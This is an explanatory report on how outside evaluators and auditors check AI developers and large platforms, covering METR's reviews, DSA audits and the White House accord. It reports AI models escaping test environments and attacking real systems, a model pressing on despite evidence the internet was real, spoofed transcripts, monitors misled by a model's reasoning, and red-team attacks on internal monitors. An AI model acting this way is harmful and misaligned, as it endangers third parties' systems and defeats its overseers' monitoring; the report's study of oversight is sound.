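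METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very resistant to the companies' security measures. METR couldn't have answered this just by testing a model before release, because the answer depends on what the agents can access inside the company and who is watching them.

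The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But each company could redact or anonymize nonpublic information about itself, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the project silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its nonpublic information.

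The option to leave silently is worse for readers than the redactions. Under the agreement, a fifth company could have joined, received an alarming private report and left, and the public report would have looked the same. Nothing suggests that this happened.

METR admitted that its need for good working relationships with companies affected its decisions. That need was one reason METR offered the silent exit, and it made METR slower to object to redactions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

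Access dependence is an auditor's reliance on a company's continued willingness to let it see systems, documents and staff. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it largely avoids fee dependence, although developers give it free use of their models. But it couldn't have written the Frontier Risk Report without the four companies' cooperation, and it tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. METR can't replace lost access to OpenAI or Anthropic the way an accounting firm can replace a lost client's fees with another client's.

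METR stands by its conclusions, and the omissions it describes were probably minor, since any careful author would drop a claim that is hard to defend. Avoiding comparisons may have hurt readers more, because a regulator or a customer would like to know which of the four companies had the weakest monitoring, and few outsiders were in a better position than METR to tell them.

### Attacks on the developers' monitoring

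In 2025, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors but dropped the idea. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

These exercises are much better evidence than a questionnaire. Engineers who say that their monitor works may not know about a vulnerability in it, and asking more engineers won't help if none of them has found it. The exercises can't show that a system is safe, though. If one person finds several vulnerabilities in three weeks, there are probably more.

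### The transcripts that Anthropic missed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on July 30 it reported three incidents.

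In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems during a test. Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

The July report depended on a false assertion that the search had covered all the relevant runs. There is no sign that anyone hid the missing transcripts.

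An auditor who checked the July report by drawing 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six runs involved in the three known incidents. An auditor who read every transcript would have found all six runs but still missed the fourth incident, because that run wasn't in the collection.

To find it, the auditor would have had to start somewhere else. One outside partner had built the tests in all four incidents. The auditor could have asked it for a list of its tests, used Anthropic's computing records to find every run of each test, and checked whether those runs were among the 141,006. Financial auditors use the same approach to look for unrecorded debts.

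METR's involvement led Anthropic to discover the missing set. In 2025, METR's request for details had similarly led Anthropic to correct its answer about training pressure on the chain of thought. A developer may learn a lot just by preparing its records for someone else to read.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small sample for judging how many the search misses. A search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time.

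Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, which is what they had written in their chains of thought. Anthropic later reran one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its transcript, with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude had said.

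In effect, Anthropic had accepted an assertion from its own model. When it tested its new automated monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, some of them also wrongly accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring.

Transcripts can also be false. METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, and 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. An auditor who wants to know what a model did should therefore compare its transcripts with logs the model could not have altered.

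METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents too. It will have wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs, but both sides must agree to any extension.

### Near-employee access and its critics

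In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent, doesn't have enough staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have a conflict of interest.

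Gyges is clearly right about authority, since Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The social ties are also a real problem, but they are hard to avoid because few people can evaluate the most advanced models and many of them know each other. METR could at least keep staff with close personal ties to a developer off that developer's assessments, and tell readers that it does. It may be able to fix the staffing problem, since it secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. However, donors presumably support METR partly because developers give it access, so losing that access could eventually reduce its funding too.

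METR acknowledged that it had not designed the Frontier Risk Report project to provide robust accountability. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. In Cotra's view, companies don't make standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control.

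The critics and METR agree on much of what METR can do now. They differ more on whether a weak check is worth having. Gyges suspects that embedding METR could help Anthropic evade real oversight, while Cotra wants more of the evidence published so that people can develop standards from it. METR's work seems well worth having as long as nobody mistakes it for bank supervision, but Amodei's comparison makes that mistake more likely.

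Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it would show the information to evaluators and let them publish evidence and conclusions. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

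METR's terms improved at about the same time. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their October review under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though Anthropic did neither. Under the approach METR published in October, a developer can still redact nonpublic information, but METR can tell readers about the redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

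Giving up the veto matters even if Anthropic would never have used it. An evaluator who knows the company can block a review has a reason to soften it before anyone at the company reads it.

### The November 2026 assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with employees and studied data on training, computing power, staffing and the test scores of unreleased models.

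Most of the team thought Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at about double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that pace. The main statistical estimate, based on an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

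Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. The models' test scores therefore came from Anthropic. METR varied the assumptions in its analysis, which is a good way to check whether the conclusion depends on the method but can't reveal a mistake in the scores. Deloitte had the same problem with its client's discount report. An auditor could have checked Anthropic's scores by rerunning a few of the benchmarks on one unreleased model of its choice.

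Nothing suggests that the scores were wrong, and it is not obvious whether Anthropic would want to overstate or understate them. Rapid progress may impress investors, and it supports Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, but it also makes Anthropic's models look more dangerous. So an auditor should look for errors in both directions.

METR treated informal Slack polls of employees as very loose evidence. Employees voted with emoji, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In the interviews, one researcher said people now tried many more ideas because AI had made experiments quicker to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. This disagreement is mildly reassuring, because employees coached by the company would probably have given more similar answers.

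Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

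The missing material included METR's analysis of possible research bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR had found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. Readers can't check the reasoning behind this finding, which is one of METR's most important.

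METR disclosed these limits, so it did not present Anthropic's claims as verified. But readers have to take METR's word for much of what it saw, and METR wrote that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Readers of a financial audit see even less of the evidence, but they have better reasons to trust the auditor because inspectors can examine its working papers and investors can sue it.

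The redactions also matter more because METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another competent reader might have reached a different conclusion from it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

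Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR thought calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

The public statement was accurate in the narrow sense that 1.97 is less than 2, but nobody can measure research speed that precisely. If 1.97 is the best estimate and the typical error is 20% in either direction, there is about a 47% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's suspicion that its estimate was too high would lower that chance, but probably not enough to justify a plain "not yet".

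The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for automated research. In its companion review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

A reviewer with only the public report would have had little reason to question the sentence. METR could compare it with the private version, and any evaluator with similar access could easily do the same for every important claim. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR publish the unflattering comparison.

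### Levels of access

Readers often can't tell how much an evaluator saw. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, based on what evaluators can do with the model, what information they receive and how much time they have.

At AL1, the evaluator can question the model and read its answers, but gets very little other information about it. At AL2, the evaluator gets substantial information and can see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. At AL3, the evaluator gets comprehensive information and full access to the model's internals, and can train the model further to see what abilities emerge. The researchers suggest that AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while AL3 might suit a model that is far more capable than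 earlier ones.

Lack of time can severely limit an assessment. Charnock and colleagues note that the outside evaluators Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is at the short end of their scale. The long end is more than 20 working days.

METR's November assessment doesn't fit any of the levels, because METR had extensive information and 11 weeks but couldn't use the unreleased models. That isn't necessarily a flaw, since the levels are for tests of dangerous capabilities and METR was studying the pace of research. The levels also describe only what an evaluator can see, not what it can publish.

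| METR's work in 2026 | Use of unreleased models | Internal information | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Yes, with raw reasoning | Wide range, from four companies | Could redact or leave silently, but not veto |
| Misalignment review (October) | No | One internal report | Could redact or veto |
| Research acceleration (November) | No | Extensive data and about 15 interviews | Could redact, but METR could say so |

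Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees some of a model's internals may be able to work out its size and design, and that one who works with several developers may accidentally carry knowledge between them. They think safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and records of which files an evaluator opened, can probably handle most of the risk.

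METR already has its own strict confidentiality rules. It gives unreleased models animal codenames and limits knowledge of them to the researchers involved. Staff may not comment on developers on the basis of nonpublic information, and METR warns them that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal a secret. These rules probably make developers more willing to give METR access, but they also mean that outsiders shouldn't take METR's silence about a developer as a sign that all is well.

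### Employees who talk to evaluators

Access to staff is useful only if the staff feel free to speak. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety.

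Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. A company can reasonably object if an employee sends an evaluator secrets that the agreement with the evaluator doesn't cover, but it could also use a rule against doing so to punish someone for an embarrassing disclosure.

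The dismissals could weaken future interviews at OpenAI even if they were justified, because other employees may not know exactly what is allowed. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Suppose an evaluator interviews 15 employees, and three of them know about a serious problem. If each of the three has a 50% chance of mentioning it, the evaluator has an 88% chance of hearing about it. If fear reduces each person's chance to 10%, the evaluator's chance falls to 27%. In both cases, an evaluator who heard nothing could truthfully report that 15 interviews had turned up no concerns.

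It would help if developers gave employees clear permission in advance to share confidential information with evaluators. Anthropic's agreement on the four incidents, for example, lets employees share such information with METR. Evaluators should also tell readers who chose the interviewees, whether the company knew their names, and whether a manager was present.

### Parliament's request for the full report

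On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's November assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote on December 4 that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

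Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and arguing that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee.

Byrne has the better argument, because competitors would learn nothing from a copy that stayed confidential. Anthropic might worry about leaks, or expect other parliaments to make the same request, but it could manage those risks by letting a few people read the report on its premises. Members of Parliament would probably struggle to interpret training data on their own, so they would also need a technical adviser.

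The UK AI Security Institute has the expertise and already works with Anthropic, so it could read the full report and tell the committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. But it needs developers' cooperation to test their models, so it might be reluctant to annoy one. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would get the evidence to readers who don't depend on the company's goodwill.

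## Audits of large online platforms under European law

METR sees what AI developers agree to show it, but large online platforms in the European Union must open their systems to an auditor under the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on illegal content and other online harms. The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Their published audits from 2024 to 2026 are probably the best guide to how private auditors examine complex algorithms when the law requires evidence.

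### The rules on evidence

Under Article 37 of the DSA, each of these companies must hire and pay an auditor every year, so auditors depend on them for fees. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the 12 months before the audit, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and can't take a fee that depends on the result. The company has to check the auditor's independence before hiring it.

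The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, set out the details of these audits in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Auditors must reach reasonable assurance on each obligation separately. Each conclusion can be positive, positive with comments or negative, and if auditors can't reach one, they must explain why. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

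The platform must give auditors access to the documents, personal data, algorithms, test environments and staff they need, including those of its contractors. Auditors choose their own samples and must justify the sample size and method. Their reports must describe the tests and evidence they used, and include their contract with the platform.

Auditors have more discretion over how hard to test. They must always test the platform's internal controls, but they must directly test compliance with an obligation, for example by experimenting on an algorithm, only if they have reasonable doubts or think it necessary. An auditor that starts with few doubts may therefore run few direct tests. The regulation also lets auditors use their professional judgment to decide whether evidence is reliable. It has no equivalent of the clause in Facebook's 2019 privacy order that bars findings relying primarily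 on management's assertions.

The more serious weakness is that auditors base their criteria on benchmarks the platform supplies. If a platform meets its own benchmark but the auditor has reservations about it, the conclusion should be "positive with comments", which still counts as compliance. PwC was in a similar position when it assessed Facebook against criteria Facebook had written. DSA auditors can at least criticize the benchmark in public and draw on the Commission's guidance.

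### The first three rounds

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Two smaller firms, FTI Consulting and Holistic AI, audited X and Wikipedia respectively. Tech Policy Press's *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* noted that many of the big firms already had relationships with the platforms. Of the 19 services, only X and AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, changed auditors for the second round.

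KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares auditors' conclusions on individual obligations in the first two rounds of audits.

| Conclusion on an obligation | 2024 (19 services) | 2025 (23 services) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The figures in each column add up to 100%, so they evidently leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. KPMG calls the trend a steady improvement, though it audits some of these platforms.

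The overall opinions look much worse, but readers can learn very little from them. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative one. A single failed obligation is enough for a negative overall opinion, and a service with 50 obligations and a 6% chance of failing each would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one.

Auditors were toughest on specific duties. For instance, a platform must promptly tell anyone who reports illegal content what it decided and how to challenge the decision. In 2025, 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15% a year earlier. Auditors also found published statistics that did not match the platforms' internal data, and decisions that platforms had not sent to the Commission's public database. Zornetta (2026) studied the first 19 reports in *Beyond Self-Reporting* and concluded that platforms' disclosures can be unreliable even when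 the law requires them.

By contrast, only 5% of conclusions in 2025 were negative on the much vaguer duty to identify and assess "systemic risks", such as threats to elections or children. Platforms may be better at writing risk assessments than at sending notices, but it is also much easier for an auditor to show that a notice was late than that a risk assessment was inadequate. Most of AI developers' safety claims are more like risk assessments than notices.

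The third round is still incomplete. Scott and Jahangir (2026) found in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that generative AI now appears throughout the platforms' own risk assessments. TikTok, for example, reported labeling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether that included all the synthetic content on the platform. To estimate how many videos TikTok had missed, an auditor would have to examine a sample of unlabeled videos.

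### A setting on Facebook

The DSA requires platforms that offer several ways of ordering posts to let users choose between them at any time, through a control that is easy to reach. Facebook claimed to offer such a control. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) quotes EY's 2024 report on how the firm tested this claim. EY "inspected the Facebook service", found that the control was available and directly accessible, and reached a positive conclusion.

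EY checked the service itself here rather than accepting an assertion, and the test fits the wording of the law fairly well. But the test as described would not reveal whether the control did anything, because EY would have seen the same menu even if a software fault had left every user's feed unchanged.

EY went further at YouTube, where it compared the recommendations before and after changing the setting. At TikTok, KPMG asked whether the controls had worked throughout the audited period, and said it could not obtain enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommendation systems. Auditors thus tested the same legal duty in three different ways, and KPMG's test, which was the most demanding, led to the least favorable conclusion.

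Solarova and her coauthors found that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted limits on what it could check, while other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. The researchers read only four reports, in public versions without the confidential annexes, so some auditors may have done more than they published. Still, the pattern is worrying because auditors could learn to keep quiet about what they couldn't check. Under the Commission's regulation, an auditor should give a negative conclusion only when it has good evidence of a breach. If it merely lacks evidence, it should explain why it can't reach a conclusion.

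The researchers recommend that auditors create test accounts, make them behave like real users and record how the algorithm responds. They cite a study of the explanations TikTok gives users for its recommendations. TikTok told accounts that had never posted a comment "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos they saw. An auditor who only confirmed that TikTok provides explanations would have missed this. Viewing ten videos from an account that had never commented would have given the auditor about a 98% chance of seeing at least one false explanation, if the errors were spread evenly.

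In *Doing Audits Right?*, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) recommend that auditors review samples of content to assess how well a platform removes illegal content across millions of posts, which test accounts can't show. A sample drawn after moderation shows what users see, but they point out that it leaves out everything the platform has already removed. An auditor also needs a sample from before moderation to judge what the platform catches and what it removes by mistake.

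### Children who give a false age

Platforms may not show a user advertisements based on profiling if they know "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. According to Solarova and her coauthors, EY's 2024 audit of Facebook defined reasonable certainty by the age the user had stated. Facebook showed no advertisements at all to users it identified as minors, and EY reached a positive conclusion.

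A 13-year-old who signed up with a 1995 birth date would count as an adult under this definition. Facebook could show targeted advertisements to that child, and even a flawless test of its advertising system would find no breach. EY would have learned more by asking whether Facebook had other estimates of its users' ages and how often those estimates differed from the stated ages.

Facebook's definition has a reasonable legal defense because the same article doesn't require platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. In YouTube's report, EY made a stronger claim but gave readers less information to judge it. EY said it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube correctly separated minors from adults, but didn't publish the method or the error rate.

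In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article by KPMG staff, says that under the guidelines platforms can no longer rely on self-declared ages alone. The guidelines aren't binding, they concern the general duty to keep minors safe rather than the rule on advertisements, and they came out after the period EY audited, so they don't prove its conclusion wrong. But they give later auditors a standard that the platforms did not write. Meta said in its 2026 risk assessment that it had "fully integrated" the guidelines, a claim its auditor can now test.

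An auditor can also reject a platform's reasoning. In 2026, Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, did not accept the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub was paying FTI, so this is good evidence that an auditor's dependence on fees doesn't always decide the result.

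### Risk assessments and X's change of auditor

Albert read all the first-round conclusions on systemic risk and found that auditors had mostly checked procedures. They asked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a measure against it, rather than whether it had judged the risks correctly. For example, platforms must assess the risks of a major new feature before launching it, and auditors of at least three services recommended clearer policies on when to do this but did not say that any particular feature should have been assessed.

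FTI was tougher on X. The company said it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but could not produce it when FTI asked. FTI counted gaps like this against X and gave negative conclusions on parts of the company's risk assessment and its measures to reduce risk. FTI also rightly declined to conclude that X had kept the required supporting documents, because it could not verify that they existed.

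A platform must either carry out its auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's ongoing investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired the accounting firm BDO, which gave no conclusions on the obligations under investigation. Albert calls the switch a possible sign of "audit capture". X may have had other reasons for changing firms, and some EU audit rules require rotation. But the rules let a platform replace a critical auditor with one it could expect to stay silent.

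BDO was following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to reach a conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts that the DSA permits such refusals.

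The auditors' reason for declining to conclude is not very convincing. Financial auditors often have to give an opinion on a company that a regulator is investigating, and the regulator may know more in that case too. Declining to conclude is still better than accepting an assertion without evidence. Auditors could help readers more by publishing the tests they ran and what they found, even without a conclusion.

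### The auditors and the Commission compared

The Commission's decisions should make it possible to check whether auditors were right. So far they allow very little direct comparison.

| Service | Auditor on systemic risk | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | KPMG declined to conclude (2024) | €550 million fine for failing to assess and reduce risks (2026) |
| X | FTI negative on some duties (2024); BDO declined to conclude (2025) | €120 million fine, but over transparency duties (2025) |
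| Temu | No published audit by December 2025 | €200 million fine for breaches similar to AliExpress's (2026) |

AliExpress is the closest match. The Commission fined it 550 million euros after finding that it had failed to deal adequately with unsafe and counterfeit goods. The decision covers conduct until at least June 2025 (Corder, 2026, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*). KPMG's first audit covered at most a year from late August 2023, so the periods overlap only partly. KPMG recommended a clearer policy on when to carry out extra risk assessments but declined to say whether AliExpress had met its duties on systemic risk. AliExpress calls the fine disproportionate and says it does not reflect the improvements the company has made.

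The legal tests also differ. KPMG would have had to reach reasonable assurance using criteria based on AliExpress's benchmarks, whereas the Commission decides for itself what the law requires. A platform could meet a low benchmark and still break the law, so a positive audit and a fine could each be correct under the test applied.

The Commission fined X in December 2025 for a misleading verification badge and poor access to information, including a defective advertising archive, so the fine can't confirm FTI's criticisms. The Commission was still investigating how X handled systemic risks. If it later finds that X breached its obligations on those risks, that would support FTI's judgment.

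More Commission decisions may not do much to show whether auditors' conclusions are right. The Commission investigates before it finds a breach, and most auditors stop reaching conclusions about an obligation once the Commission starts investigating it, so there is often no conclusion to compare with the eventual decision. By January 2026 the Commission had opened 15 investigations, according to KPMG, and in November the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding of breach against TikTok.

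Auditors were also inconsistent about how investigations should affect the overall opinion. In 2025, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although X had no negative conclusions on individual obligations. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook and Instagram for the same reason. Zalando, an online fashion retailer, also had many obligations without a conclusion, but its auditor said it lacked sufficient evidence. This disclosure is more useful because it gives the Commission something to follow up.

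Opinions on the audits' value vary widely. Deloitte, which carried out some of them, says in its *Internet regulation spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* that the results "paint a rich picture of the state of compliance". The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) calls the first reports repetitive and "not very ambitious". Each description fits a different part of the reports. Auditors produced useful findings on notices and statistics, but established much less about whether platforms had understood and reduced serious risks.

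### New York City's bias audits

New York City has a much narrower audit law, Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year, and the employers must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor mainly calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The city's rules set no minimum ratio.

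The employer or the tool's seller usually supplies the data, and the rules don't require the auditor to check whether the data are complete, so the ratios may leave out people whom an earlier filter rejected. The narrow task does have an advantage, because another auditor with the same file should get the same answer, while few conclusions about systemic risk could be reproduced that way.

Enforcement has been weak. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints about these tools in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When staff tested the city's complaint line, 75% of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right place.

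### ChatGPT's first audit

The European rules will soon apply to a frontier developer. In August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the additional duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*), and its auditor must finish the first report within a year of that deadline. These duties are separate from the EU's rules for developers of general-purpose AI models.

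The audit will cover matters such as illegal content, children's safety and the risks of the service, so it won't necessarily examine how OpenAI trains its models or whether they might escape its control. But OpenAI will have to give the auditor access to any data, systems and staff the auditor needs, and the auditor will have to describe its tests publicly.

OpenAI will also supply the benchmarks. If it reported that ChatGPT responds safely to 99% of messages about suicide, the auditor could rerun OpenAI's test and confirm the figure. The auditor would learn more by writing its own test conversations, including long ones in several languages, and by checking how OpenAI decided what counts as safe.

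## What new commitments and laws require of AI auditors

OpenAI's audit under European platform law will examine ChatGPT as a service. Most outside checks of frontier developers' safety claims will probably be done under three other documents: a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies, an Illinois law, and an EU code of practice. None of the three bars findings that rely primarily on management's assertions, as Facebook's 2019 privacy order does.

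### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord calls for four layers of control. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems. An internal team and an independent external "auditor or evaluator" should each check that the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

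Large listed companies organize their financial controls in much the same way, but their auditors have to follow detailed rules on evidence and independence. The accord has no equivalent rules.

The board committee could help, because an auditor who can't get a log from the engineers can complain to the directors, but it isn't a reliable safeguard. In 2017 EY warned Wirecard's supervisory board about missing evidence, then signed a clean opinion a week later without most of it.

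The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the administration's displeasure. The FTC could treat a broken public promise as deceptive, as it did with Facebook, but that seems unlikely while the White House prefers self-policing.

In 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made similarly vague voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology (Fortune, 2023).

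### The December dates

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, after officials met the six companies, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to a deadline of December 31 for setting up internal teams and hiring outside auditors to "monitor model safety" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

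Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and its auditor might not report for years.

The companies will also hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls those auditors will assess. An auditor might therefore help write the standards and then judge the company against them, and the experiments on advisers suggest that it would struggle to be impartial. If the company writes the standards alone, the auditor will be judging it against standards it set for itself, as PwC did at Facebook.

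The December wording also describes a different job, which is monitoring models. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a developer's controls work, and monitoring is one of those controls. A firm that watches for dangerous behavior on a developer's behalf can't independently judge whether the monitoring works well. The White House was probably writing loosely, since the phrase covers the internal team as well, but a developer that would rather have a contractor than an auditor could cite it.

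### Illinois's audit law

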